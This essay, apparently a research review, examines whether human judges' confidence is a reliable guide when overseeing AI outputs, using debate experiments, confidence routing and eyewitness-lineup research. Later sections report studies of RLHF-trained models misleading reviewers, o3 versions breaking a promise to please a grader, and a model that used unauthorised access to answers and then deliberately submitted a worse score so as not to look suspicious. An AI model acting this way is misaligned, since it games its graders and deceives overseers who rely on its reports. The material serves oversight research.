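Speaking order seemed to matter more than any device. Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues treat this as an effect of order, since the truthful side spoke first in two stories and second in the other two. But each story kept the same order in every version, so the gap could also come from the stories themselves, which differed greatly in difficulty. Khan and colleagues randomised the position of the answers and found very little positional bias in human judges who had read a debate.

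Self-reported expertise predicted accuracy no better than confidence did. Judges with more experience of judging or taking part in debates were not more accurate. Judges who said they knew detective stories and puzzles well were right 42% of the time, compared with 58% for those who said they did not. Judges who were familiar with the specific device used in the debate were no less likely to be misled by it.

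Spotting the manipulation did not help judges find the culprit. The 88 judges who correctly named the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges, but the two groups were about equally accurate (52% and 51%). The devices supported the truth in half of the debates, so distrusting the manipulated side hurt as often as it helped.

The kind of evidence judges cited may be a more promising guide to accuracy than their confidence. Judges who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Most of the difference comes from one story about a stolen necklace, where 29 of the 34 judges who cited physical evidence were right, compared with 4 of the other 16. In the easiest story, judges who cited physical evidence did slightly worse than the others. A developer would need to randomly assign some judges to focus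 on physical evidence before concluding that doing so helps.

### Routing by the AI's confidence

The AI's own confidence rating can also be used to choose which cases people see. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from answers by the company's Gemini models. Raters judged whether each sentence was factually accurate, and the experimenters compared their ratings with labels from high-quality human raters.

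The AI rater searched the web, selected evidence and gave a rating. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and took the most common rating. They measured its confidence as the share of the remaining runs that gave that rating. This method avoids asking the model how sure it is, and its confidence scores were fairly well calibrated in this task.

The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Individual people, who could also search the web, were right on 75.1%, and the majority vote of several people was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right on 60.5% and the human majority was right on 71.3%.

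Routing by confidence uses this difference. The AI's rating stands when its confidence is above the threshold, and people rate everything else. The AI was right on about 92.4% of the 1,638 sentences it kept, so overall accuracy was:

(1,638 × .924 + 280 × .713) ÷ 1,918 ≈ 89.3%

Routing produced correct ratings for about 30 more sentences than using the AI alone. The gain was small because people rated only 15% of the sentences, which also meant little human work. Jain and colleagues picked the 62% threshold because it did well on these same sentences, so the gain might be slightly smaller on new ones. Any threshold below about 74% would have improved on the AI alone.

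The method works only if the AI's confidence tracks its accuracy and people do not fail on the same sentences as the AI. The accuracy of people's majority vote fell from 80.6% overall to 71.3% on the sentences where the AI was uncertain, while the AI's accuracy fell much further. A developer who estimated human accuracy from a full range of outputs would therefore overestimate the accuracy of people who see only the uncertain ones.

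Jain and colleagues then tested whether the AI could help people with those sentences, even though it was worse at them. Search results and selected quotations raised individual accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict did not significantly improve accuracy overall, because people followed the AI when it was wrong as well as when it was right. Showing two opposed AI analyses side by side, a one-round form of debate, did not help either.

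In a further round, the majority vote of people who saw the evidence was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which raised the whole system's accuracy to 91.3%. Some of that improvement may have come from practice, because people from earlier rounds could take part again. In the last round, when raters had more experience, the evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing them the AI's full analysis with its verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

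The study does not break down people's accuracy by their own confidence. Raters could say that they were unable to assess a sentence confidently, but the researchers marked that response as wrong. So the results show that developers can use an AI's confidence to decide when to ask people, but they don't show whether those people know when they are right. A developer could add a second step, using a cut-off like Khan and colleagues' 75% to accept confident human verdicts and pass the rest to an expert. That step would not help if the judges were like those in the detective debates.

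### What went with informative confidence

The table compares the four debate experiments that collected enough confidence ratings to analyse.

| Experiment | What the judge could check | Accuracy in debates | Accuracy by confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Genuine quotations from the story | 84% | 88% at 95% confidence or more |
| Khan and colleagues | Genuine quotations from the story | 88% | 94% at 75% confidence or more, in debates the judge only read |
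| Rahman and colleagues | Citations, but not the sources | 70% | Overconfident, most of all above 80%; no figures by level |
| Liu and colleagues | Only the consistency of the debate | About 52% | Flat; below 50% at the top two ratings |

Confidence was most useful where judges had verified quotations and were already right most of the time, as signal detection theory predicts. But the experiments cannot show that the quotations were responsible. Khan and colleagues' judges had also passed a selection process and judged many debates, while Liu and colleagues' judges had one practice round and one debate each. The judges in the first experiment also had genuine quotations, but they were overconfident when they were nearly certain.

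Comparisons within an experiment are safer than comparisons between experiments. All three experiments that compared debate with consultancy found better calibration in debate, across human and AI debaters and quite different questions. This is the most consistent result in this research, but it does not prove that debate makes judges better at knowing when they are right. If judges state the same high confidence under both protocols but are right more often in debates, the gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks even if they are no better at telling which of their verdicts are right. To separate the two explanations, researchers could measure how well confidence distinguishes right verdicts from wrong ones under each protocol, using the area under the ROC curve.

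These consultants were also wrong half the time, so the results may not apply to an adviser that is usually right, like the one in Recchia and colleagues' open consultancy.

Some comparisons between experiments make little sense, because a rating of 6 out of 7 has no fixed equivalent in percentages. The 94% and 88% in the table also cover different ranges of confidence, since Khan and colleagues' figure includes every verdict given with at least 75% confidence. In the detective experiment, each person gave only one verdict, so accuracy may have looked flat across confidence levels partly because people used the scale differently. The other experiments collected several verdicts from each judge, so their data could show whether individual judges were more accurate when they were more confident.

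These results aren't directly comparable with the 97% accuracy of highly confident witnesses at fair lineups, because that figure leaves out filler picks. Counting filler picks lowers it to 85%, which is close to the 88% accuracy of nearly certain judges of human debates. The similarity may be a coincidence, since the tasks, confidence scales and chances of guessing right all differ.

The debates also had no equivalent of a lineup without the offender, because one side always defended the right answer. A debate between two wrong answers would show whether judges become less confident when neither side is right.

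## Confidence that rises without better evidence

In the COVID-19 experiment, mainstream judges who began and ended with the wrong answer gained an average of 20 points of confidence from talking to a single AI adviser. This looks like confidence inflation, a rise in stated confidence caused by something that isn't evidence that the answer is right. But learning also makes people more confident, so a developer who sees a judge grow more confident needs a way to distinguish inflation from learning.

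### Inflation and learning

A rise in confidence is legitimate if whatever caused it is likelier to happen when the judge is right than when the judge is wrong. Bayes's theorem gives the size of the rise:

odds of being right afterwards = odds before × (chance of the cause if right ÷ chance of the cause if wrong)

A judge who is 75% sure gives odds of 3 to 1. An event that is twice as likely when the judge is right as when the judge is wrong should double the odds to 6 to 1, or about 86%. An event that is equally likely either way should leave the judge at 75%, and any rise is inflation. If the evidence justifies a rise to 80% but the judge says 95%, the extra 15 points are also inflation.

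The ratio describes what happens over many cases. Even good evidence will sometimes make a judge surer of a wrong answer, so a single mistake doesn't prove inflation.

If an officer says "good" only when a witness picks the suspect, the witness learns that they did not pick a filler. In the Houston lineups, "positive" witnesses picked 72 suspects, of whom about 69 were guilty, and 17 fillers. Before hearing anything, such a witness had about a 78% chance of being right (69 of 89). After learning that the pick was the suspect, the witness could reasonably have raised their confidence to 96% (69 of 72). But the police and the jury already know that the witness picked the suspect, so if they treat the extra confidence as new evidence, they count the same fact twice.

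A second look at the same face usually adds no evidence. The first test makes the face more familiar to the witness whether the suspect is guilty or innocent.

A second answer from the same AI model can add a little evidence. It adds none if the model always repeats itself, but many models vary between runs, and Jain and colleagues found that agreement across 50 runs was a fairly good guide to accuracy. A judge may still give the second answer too much weight by treating two runs as two independent experts. Suppose a model is right on 75% of yes-or-no questions. If its errors were independent, two matching answers would be right 90% of the time. If it instead repeats 95% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones, two matching answers are right only 76% of the time.

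Good rebuttals in a debate are evidence only if the honest side can produce them more often than the dishonest side. In the holiday debate, the point about expedited passports should persuade a judge who can check it, or who can expect the opponent to expose it if it is false, but not a judge who thinks a skilled debater could have invented an equally good point for either destination. The rhetorical devices in Liu and colleagues' detective debates were not evidence by this standard, because they supported the wrong suspect as often as the right one.

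### What feedback does to witnesses

In 1998 Wells and Bradfield tested the effect of a remark that carried no evidence, in an experiment described in *Distorted Retrospective Eyewitness Reports as Functions of Feedback and Delay* (Wells, Olson and Charman, 2003). Witnesses picked someone from a lineup that did not contain the offender, so all of them were wrong. The experimenters then told some of them, chosen at random, "Good, you identified the suspect". They told others that the suspect was someone else, and told the rest nothing.

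Witnesses who heard "good" remembered having been more certain when they made their choice. They also remembered a better view of the offender, closer attention and an easier decision, even though the feedback came after all of these. According to figures Wells gave for CBS News' *Eyewitness* (2009), about 4% of mistaken witnesses who heard nothing said they had had a great view, compared with more than a quarter of those who heard "good".

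Steblay, Wells and Douglass later combined 20 published studies with more than 7,000 participants in *The eyewitness post identification feedback effect 15 years later* (2014). Confirming feedback raised mistaken witnesses' confidence by about one standard deviation. Smalarz (2015) reports in *Pre-feedback eyewitness statements* that 29% of mistaken witnesses who received feedback reported at least 80% confidence, compared with 6% of those who did not.

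Feedback also raises the confidence of accurate witnesses, but by less, and this difference further weakens confidence as a sign of accuracy. The earlier signal detection example shows why. On its invented scale, people who are right average 1.5 and people who are wrong average 0, each with a standard deviation of 1, and anyone above 2.0 reports high confidence. Half of all decisions are correct.

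| Effect of feedback | Right, with high confidence | Wrong, with high confidence | Accuracy at high confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.9% | 2.3% | 93% |
| Adds 1.0 for everyone | 69.1% | 15.9% | 81% |
| Adds 1.0 if wrong, 0.5 if right | 50.0% | 15.9% | 76% |

If feedback raises every witness's confidence by the same amount, confidence separates accurate witnesses from mistaken ones as well as before, and a court that knew about the feedback could require a higher level of confidence. If feedback raises mistaken witnesses' confidence more, the gap between the two groups' average confidence shrinks from 1.5 to 1.0, and changing the required level can't restore it.

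In *Validating a multinomial processing tree model for measuring confidence in lineups* (Bell, Menne and Buchner, 2026), 1,565 participants watched a video of an assault by four men and then viewed four lineups. After each response, they saw a randomly assigned message saying that most people had given either the same answer or a different one. They then rated their confidence.

Among people who had picked an offender, the share who were more than 70% confident was 39% after the discouraging message and 60% after the encouraging one. Among people who had picked someone from a lineup without the offender, the share tripled, from 13% to 39%. In these two groups combined, highly confident picks were correct 70% of the time after discouragement and 53% of the time after encouragement. The study had no group without feedback, so these figures don't show how much of the gap came from encouragement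 and how much from discouragement.

The participants' added confidence was reasonable, because if most people really had given the same answer, that would have been some evidence for it. A judge's confidence can therefore be inflated even when the judge responds sensibly to what they were told.

Witnesses may be easy to influence because they have no clear memory of how sure they were, so when asked, they work it out from what they now know. A witness who is told he picked the right man, for example, may infer that he had a good view. In support of this, Wells and Bradfield found in 1999 that feedback had little effect on witnesses who had first spent three minutes thinking privately about their confidence and their view. Wells and colleagues expected that a two-day delay before the feedback would also weaken its effect, but among their 253 mistaken witnesses, neither that delay nor a two-day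 delay before the questions did so.

People also fail to notice the influence. Most witnesses in the 1998 experiments denied that the feedback had affected their answers, but their answers had changed as much as those of witnesses who admitted it. *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy* describes an even subtler case from Garrioch and Brimacombe (2001). The people running the lineups followed a script, but the experimenters had led some of them to believe that a particular face was the offender's. Witnesses who picked that face were much more confident than those tested by someone with no such belief. All the people running the lineups thought they had given no feedback, and 95% of the witnesses thought they had received none. This is one reason to have the lineup run by someone who doesn't know which face is the suspect's.

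The effect also occurs outside the laboratory. In *Postidentification Feedback Affects Real Eyewitnesses*, Wright and Skagerberg questioned 134 witnesses to real crimes in the United Kingdom before and after the witnesses learned whether they had picked the suspect. The answers witnesses gave to several questions before they learned this helped to distinguish those who had picked the suspect from those who had picked a filler.

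Inflated confidence can then mislead whoever relies on the witness. In a 2014 experiment by Smalarz and Wells, people who watched videos of testimony believed 70% of accurate witnesses and 36% of mistaken ones. When the witnesses had received confirming feedback, people believed about 63% of each group.

Smalarz tried to prevent this by videotaping some witnesses' answers before they heard any feedback, and showing the recordings to some of the people who judged their testimony. The recordings did not seem to protect the later testimony from the effects of feedback or to correct people's judgments of it. But feedback had not impaired people's ability to tell accurate witnesses from mistaken ones in this experiment, so the experiment could not show whether a recording would restore that ability. Still, a record of someone's original confidence may help little if the people who see it still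 trust the later version.

### Jennifer Thompson and Ronald Cotton

In July 1984 a man broke into the North Carolina apartment of Jennifer Thompson, a 22-year-old student, and raped her. She studied his face throughout so that she could identify him. Three days later Detective Mike Gauldin showed her six photographs. She looked at them for about five minutes and chose Ronald Cotton.

Accounts differ on how sure she was. Wixted and Wells quote the memoir she later wrote with Cotton, in which she said, "I think this is the guy." Gauldin told CBS News that she had said this was the man who raped her, and that she was sure. Either way, five minutes is a long time for recognition, which Wells says usually takes less than 15 seconds. Wixted and Wells also say that all the photographs were of suspects, so she could not have revealed a guess by picking a filler.

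Thompson told PBS that the officers then said, "We thought this might be the one." At a live lineup some days later, she hesitated between numbers four and five, asked to see them again, and picked number five, Cotton. The police told her he was the man she had picked from the photographs, and she thought, "Bingo. I did it right."

These events raised her confidence but gave her little evidence. In their first remark, the officers passed on a suspicion that rested partly on Cotton's criminal record, which a court could weigh for itself. Seeing his photograph had made her more likely to recognise him at the lineup, whether or not he was guilty. She learned from the second remark only that she had picked the same man twice, which is much like getting the same answer twice from one AI model.

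A jury convicted Cotton in January 1985. According to a PBS case summary, it did not hear that the other woman attacked that night had failed to pick him out. In 1987, before a retrial, Thompson saw the real attacker, Bobby Poole, in court and said she had never seen him in her life. A second jury convicted Cotton, who spent more than ten years in prison before DNA tests identified Poole in 1995.

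Five years later, in *I Was Certain, but I Was Wrong* (2000), Thompson wrote that she had been "completely confident" when she picked the photograph. Wixted and Wells see this as a real-world example of the distorted memory found in the feedback experiments. If Gauldin's recollection is correct, though, Thompson may have remembered her confidence accurately. Only a record of her words and confidence made at the time could have shown whether she did.

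Elizabeth Loftus, a psychologist who studies false memories, offers an explanation for why Thompson did not recognise Poole. In an experiment that Loftus demonstrated for CBS News, people study a face, then choose between an altered version of it and a new face. Most choose the altered version. When they later choose between that version and the original, they may stick with their earlier choice. Thompson had similarly been picking Cotton for three years by 1987.

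### The case for testing a witness only once

In *Test a Witness's Memory of a Suspect Only Once*, Wixted, Wells, Loftus and Garrett concluded from cases like this that police and courts should never test the same witness twice on the same suspect. This rule also covers asking a witness to identify the defendant in court.

In their account, a witness compares each face in the lineup with a memory of the offender, and the best match becomes the candidate. The comparison leaves a new, detailed memory of every face. At the next test, the suspect's face matches this newer memory in addition to any memory of the crime. The face feels more familiar, but the witness may not be able to tell where the familiarity comes from, and so may attribute it to the crime.

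Fair fillers, a warning and a blind officer prevent the second test from further contaminating the witness's memory, but they can't undo the changes the first test made. If a second look makes guilty and innocent suspects more familiar by the same amount, confident identifications become much more common and a larger share of them are wrong, as the second row of the table above roughly illustrates.

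The rule also protects evidence of innocence. The Association for Psychological Science describes the case of Charles Don Flores, whom a Texas court sentenced to death for murder. The main witness did not identify him at the first lineup but did so confidently at his trial. Wixted and colleagues argue that her first response pointed towards his innocence.

One drawback of the rule is that a witness who missed a guilty man because of a poor photograph would get no second chance. The experiment described earlier is a partial exception to the rule, because confidence remained informative at a second lineup with the same fillers, who were by then familiar. That exception does not apply when police show a witness a suspect's photograph and then put him among new faces.

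### Judges who check an AI that is usually right

No experiment has repeated the feedback studies with judges of AI outputs. The closest evidence comes from Recchia and colleagues, who studied people checking an AI they knew was right "most of the time, but not all of the time".

They first went back to a 2022 study in which Bowman and colleagues found that people talking to a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model could alone. The team thought that strategies such as cross-examining the model had helped. But in the transcripts of 399 attempts at factual questions, people who got the answer right had sent the model fewer messages (4.5 on average) than people who got it wrong (5.6), and accuracy was highest when people sent none.

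Recchia and colleagues suspect that many people simply answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. That strategy can beat both the person and the model without any checking. Suppose someone knows 30% of the answers, and the model is right 70% of the time on the others. Together they score 79%:

.30 + .70 × .70 = .79

The benefit disappears once the model knows everything the person does. The transcripts don't prove that people used this strategy, because hard questions would also produce longer conversations and more mistakes. But they weaken the case that cross-examination was responsible. On questions about long stories, which people could not have known beforehand, the number of messages made no difference.

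#### Arguments for both answers

In their first experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people four two-choice questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants stated a probability before and after talking to GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked. Before any discussion, the model had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly. Half of the participants first read arguments the model had written for both answers. The researchers hoped that considering the alternative would counter confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits existing beliefs.

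People who did not see the arguments were right 69% of the time, significantly worse than the model's 75%. Those who saw them were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model. A direct comparison found no significant overall benefit from the arguments.

Reading the arguments did make participants move less towards the model's answer, according to the extended paper by Recchia and colleagues. These participants were also right more often when that answer was wrong, although this finding came from an exploratory analysis. But their probabilities were less accurate overall, with Brier scores .046 worse than the other group's. Reading both cases may have made people more willing to disagree with the model without making them much better at knowing when to do so.

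Some participants did find real evidence. In 72 conversations they reached the right answer although the model's original answer was wrong. In 40 of these, they got the model to contradict itself, pieced together the right answer from several of its replies, or both. A contradiction is good grounds for doubt if models contradict themselves more often when they are wrong. In another 20 conversations the model argued for the right answer this time, so participants didn't need much skill.

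#### Online research

The main experiment gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 British freelancers worked through 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban. For each question they stated a probability, read GPT-4's answer, stated a second probability, spent about 20 minutes researching online without AI, and stated a third. Half of the freelancers also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

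After their research, people were more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. They would have done as well by accepting every answer, since GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, compared with 73% for the group with GPT-4's guidance and 74% for the other group. Participants who completed all 48 questions spent about 16 hours on research.

In their written explanations, many participants treated a failure to find anything against the AI's answer as support for it. One wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer". A failed search supports the answer only to the extent that it would have found a problem if one existed. Suppose the AI is right 75% of the time, and people find a contradiction for one in five wrong answers and never for a right one. Finding no contradiction should then raise their confidence in an answer from 75% to only 79%.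 Someone whose confidence rises to 90% has given too much weight to a search that misses most errors.

GPT-4's guidance does not seem to have helped people find its errors. Experts reviewed the research questions for the 12 problems that GPT-4 got wrong, and thought only 39% of the questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. People with the guidance moved towards wrong answers as much as people without it, but moved less towards right ones.

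Recchia and colleagues also found signs of learning. By the end, people had moved further towards GPT-4's answer when it was right than when it was wrong. The rise in confidence was therefore probably part learning and part inflation, but we can't tell from the published averages how much was due to each.

Another of their results is weaker evidence of learning than it seems. The odds that people gave to the correct answer roughly doubled during the research. But Recchia and colleagues averaged the logarithm of these odds, and anyone who is right more than half the time can raise that average just by becoming more confident. The two groups finished with averages of 1.15 and 1.31. A participant who put 99% on every one of GPT-4's answers would have averaged 2.30 without checking anything:

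.75 × 4.60 − .25 × 4.60 = 2.30

The experiment also had no group that gave a third rating without doing research, and none that did research before seeing the AI's answer. It therefore can't show how much of the rise came from the research, or how much smaller the rise would have been if people hadn't seen the AI's answer first. Confirmation bias is a plausible explanation, but the experiment did not isolate it.

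Recchia and colleagues say we can conclude little about scalable oversight in general from their results, because they tested only two simple protocols. However, they knew of no published experiment in which human judges using an oversight protocol had beaten open consultancy, where a frontier model argues for the answer it believes.

### A judge is supposed to change their mind

One objection to applying the witness research here is that a judge of AI outputs starts out knowing too little, and a debate or research period is meant to supply the missing information. Counting only the judge's first confidence rating would discard everything they learned. Later changes in a witness's confidence are suspect because, after the crime, the witness can learn nothing more about the offender's face from their own memory.

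The objection is right that testing an overseer "only once", before the evidence arrives, would be a mistake. In the COVID-19 debates, accuracy rose by about seven points, and judges' confidence beforehand did not predict whether their final answers were right.

But the objection doesn't make every rise in confidence acceptable. Judges often encounter evidence and other influences within the same few minutes. A judge may read a decisive quotation, hear the same claim for the third time and notice that the AI sounds certain, then report a single confidence rating. Judging by witnesses' failure to notice feedback, the judge probably can't say how much each contributed.

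The worry about a judge who returns to the same material does carry over, by inference. A reviewer who rereads an AI's proof may find a flaw, or may find the argument more convincing simply because it feels more familiar. We can't tell from the witness research which happens more often, because a proof contains details that a reader can miss the first time, while a second look at a suspect adds nothing to the memory of the crime. Unlike the police, overseers can give the same evidence to a new judge who hasn't seen or rated it before.

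### Recording confidence before and after each stage

A developer could ask the judge for a probability before they see the AI's answer, after they see it, after each round of argument, and after any research. This would show how much each stage changed the judge's estimate, and in which direction. It would also keep a record of the original ratings, which is useful because judges may later remember being more confident at the start than they were.

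The developer can't use these ratings to tell learning from inflation when nobody knows the answer to the question. It has to use questions with known answers and compare the change in confidence with the change in accuracy. Suppose judges' average confidence in their verdicts rises from 70% to 85% during a research stage, while their accuracy rises from 70% to 75%. The evidence justified 5 points of the rise in confidence, and the other 10 are inflation.

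Averages can also hide learning. If judges become surer of their right verdicts and less sure of their wrong ones, their average confidence and accuracy may both stay the same even though their confidence ratings have become more useful. The developer should therefore examine confidence separately for right and wrong verdicts, and compare Brier scores before and after the stage.

Even if the developer knows the correct answers, it can't tell from a single group's ratings what caused them to change. A judge might grow more confident during a research stage just from spending longer on the question. To find out, the developer would have to randomly assign some judges to skip the research and rate the answer again after the same delay.

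Asking judges for ratings may itself affect them. The three minutes of private thought protected witnesses from the influence of feedback, so an early rating might similarly help judges remember their doubts. It might also commit them to a first impression and make them slower to accept good evidence. Adding a group that gives only a final rating would show whether the earlier ratings matter.

Ratings cannot reveal evidence that never reached the judge. If the AI leaves out a crucial fact and the judge's research doesn't find it, the judge's confidence may rise smoothly from stage to stage, for reasons that seem good to them.

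## Wrong answers selected because they look right

A witness can confidently identify an innocent suspect who looks very like the offender, even if police run a fair lineup and give no feedback. Such a close resemblance rarely occurs by chance. In *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy*, Wixted and Wells say they found no DNA exoneration case explained by chance resemblance. But police who search for suspects with a good sketch or security-camera image will find people who look like the offender, guilty or not. Something similar may happen when developers train an AI system to produce answers that judges approve, because the wrong answers that remain after training will be the ones that look right.

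### Michael McAlister

In February 1986, a man in a stocking mask and a plaid shirt dragged a young woman at knifepoint from the laundry room of an apartment complex in Richmond, Virginia. She fought him off and saw the lower part of his face. Police drew a sketch from her description. According to the NZ Herald, it resembled Michael McAlister, whom police knew from a few incidents of public indecency. A detective asked McAlister to put on a plaid shirt, photographed him and added the picture to a photo lineup.

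Nobody else in the lineup wore a shirt like McAlister's, according to Fox News' *Virginia man wrongfully convicted of attempted rape is exonerated*. The lineup also left out Norman Derr, a serial rapist who lived nearby and looked a lot like McAlister. The victim picked McAlister, and no other evidence at the trial linked him to the attack. The men who arrested and prosecuted him had believed in his innocence for more than 20 years, according to Miller & Chevalier (2015), the law firm that represented him. McAlister spent 29 years in prison before Derr confessed and the governor pardoned McAlister in 2015.

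The shirt would have made McAlister stand out whatever his face looked like, so we can't tell how much the resemblance contributed. Wixted and Wells also don't report how confident the victim was. But the case shows how police who search for a resemblance can count the same evidence twice. The sketch that led them to McAlister was based on the victim's memory, and so was the identification that seemed to confirm he was the right man.

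Better sketches do not remove the danger. Tu and Wixted (2025), in *Can We Trust the Wanted Poster*, found that a witness's confidence in a sketch predicts how closely it resembles the person. Police could use that confidence to choose which sketches to rely on. But a closer likeness will presumably also lead them to innocent people who look more like the culprit.

### Lookalikes from face-recognition searches

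Police now also use software to compare a camera image with a gallery, a database of driving-licence or booking photographs. If the offender is not in the gallery, the closest match is an innocent person. A larger gallery is more likely to contain an innocent person who closely resembles the offender.

In *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026) tested how such matches affect the accuracy of lineups. For each lineup, students at the University of Notre Dame studied a photograph of a man, sorted eight more photographs by whether they showed him, and took a one-minute break. They then viewed six faces one at a time. Some lineups contained the man they had studied. In the others, the researchers replaced him with the closest match from a gallery of 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 booking photographs and kept the same five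 fillers.

| Person in the suspect's place | Students picked him | Students picked a filler | Students picked nobody | Average confidence after any pick (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The man they had studied | 55% | 15% | 30% | 7.5 |
| Closest match of 500 | 8% | 32% | 60% | 5.8 |
| Closest match of 5,000 | 9% | 34% | 57% | 5.4 |
| Closest match of 24,000 | 20% | 42% | 38% | 6.2 |

Students picked the innocent lookalike more than twice as often when he came from the largest gallery. If half of all lineups contained the offender, these figures imply that an identified suspect would be guilty 87% of the time with the smallest gallery and 73% with the largest.

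The lookalike from the largest gallery was also picked 2.4 times as often as the average filler. The usual estimate of mistaken suspect picks in real lineups is the number of filler picks divided by five. Here, that estimate would have missed more than half of the mistaken suspect picks.

Argueta and colleagues conclude that larger galleries also make witnesses more confident in their mistakes, but the evidence is weaker. Students who picked someone were significantly more confident with the largest gallery than with the middle one, but not than with the smallest. The confidence averages also include filler picks, which outnumbered picks of the lookalike by two to one. And only six lookalikes came from the largest gallery, so one or two unusually good ones could have greatly affected the results.

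Real searches cover far more faces. Before police in Michigan wrongly arrested Robert Williams, they had searched about 49 million photographs, and an examiner had chosen his from 243 candidates. Having an examiner choose may not help much, because in a large gallery all the top candidates tend to look like the offender. Argueta and colleagues cite a study in which more accurate software made examiners less accurate, because its lists contained more faces easily confused with the right one. This suggests that as AI systems improve and their remaining mistakes look more like correct answers, reviewers could face the same problem.

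### Training on human approval

Training an AI system on human approval penalises the mistakes that people notice and rewards the ones they miss. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, argues that this concentrates mistakes where reviewers are least likely to catch them, and could make them harder to spot over time. This can happen without the AI intending to deceive anyone. The paper doesn't measure the effect, and it acknowledges that many mistakes by current models are still fairly easy to catch.

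In an early test, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained two small language models for *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. One answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. The training reward imitated human judgement. For stories, it came from a model trained on human ratings, either of similar arguments or of chatbot answers in general. For programs, it depended on whether the code passed the two simplest tests in a benchmark.

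People then judged outputs from before and after this training without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each story question, with the story in front of them, or ten minutes for each program.

| Task and reward | Share of people's judgments that were wrong | Share of wrong outputs that people accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, ratings of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
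| Stories, general chatbot ratings | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, people's approval rate rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, although the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. The story model had become better at inventing evidence and arguing consistently for a wrong answer. The programs were harder to read, and some faulty ones passed every test the reviewers wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the wrong outputs misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause.

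Reviewers' confidence was only a limited guide to which answers were wrong. After the model was trained, people were more often 100% sure that a wrong answer about a story was right. For programs, wrong approvals rose mainly at 75% confidence, perhaps because reviewers knew the problems were difficult. Wen and colleagues warn against treating the ratings as true probabilities because the payment scheme discouraged people from saying 50%.

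Later work raised doubts about the story results. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (ICLR Blogposts), Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll report that the training code cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model did not receive the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding plausible but could not check it against the story.

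They repeated the training in one of the two story settings with full stories, a newer language model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward while becoming less accurate. That problem also disappeared when they put the shortened stories back, so the newer model and the other changes explain part of the improvement. But with the shortened stories, accuracy stayed close to guessing.

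*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* does not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, and it accepts that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. It includes a reply from the original researchers, who defend their setup as realistic. They point out that many developers shorten long inputs, and that human raters with little time cannot check a long document either.

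That defence is reasonable for some kinds of oversight, but it limits what the experiment shows. A model with access to the story can gain approval by being right as well as by being persuasive, while a model that cannot find the right answer can only be persuasive. The danger should therefore be greatest on questions that the AI cannot answer and the judge cannot check.

### Models that act on what their grader rewards

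Training on approval can favour misleading answers even if the model has no information about who is judging it. A model that has learned what its grader rewards could also adapt its answers to that grader. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues tested for this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), using versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training.

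They trained copies of each version on invented documents. One set described an automated grader that rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI leaders who wanted honesty. The other set reversed the two preferences. The model then had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool during a coding task it could finish only by breaking that promise.

A version from late in training broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when they said it rewarded honesty. An early version did so 40% and 24% of the time, so the gap between the two conditions grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Later versions also sided with the grader more on average in tests of harmless coding style choices, although the increase was small or uncertain in some tests.

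This is strong evidence that the later version acted on what it predicted the grader would reward, even against its developer's wishes. But the grader was software, so the experiment does not show that models treat human judges the same way.

Højmark and colleagues also describe a case from Anthropic's own report on Claude Mythos. The model had gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, but it deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model chose its score to look plausible, so a judge who relied on plausibility would have found it reassuring.

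### The most convincing of ten wrong answers

We can extend the earlier signal detection example to estimate how much this kind of selection matters. In that example, correct answers averaged 1.5 on the judge's scale and wrong answers averaged 0. The threshold for high confidence was 2.0, and 2.28% of wrong answers passed it.

Now suppose that each wrong answer the judge sees is the most convincing of N wrong candidates. The chance that it scores above 2.0 is:

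1 − (1 − .0228)^N

This is about 21% for N = 10 and 90% for N = 100. Correct answers still pass 30.9% of the time, so if half of the answers are correct, high-confidence accuracy for N = 10 is:

.309 ÷ (.309 + .206) ≈ 60%

The table gives accuracy at each confidence level, including the case where each correct answer is also the most convincing of N correct candidates.

| What the judge sees | High confidence | Medium confidence | Low confidence |
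|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 93% | 81% | 68% |
| Wrong answers are the best of 10 | 60% | 39% | 37% |
| Wrong answers are the best of 100 | 26% | 66% | Over 99% |
| All answers are the best of 10 | 83% | 8% | Under 1% |
| All answers are the best of 100 | 53% | Under 1% | Under 1% |

When each wrong answer is the most convincing of 100, the wrong answers average about 2.5 on the scale, well above the correct ones. An answer that seems only slightly convincing is therefore almost certainly correct. A developer who kept only the answers the judge accepted most confidently would be keeping the ones most likely to be wrong.

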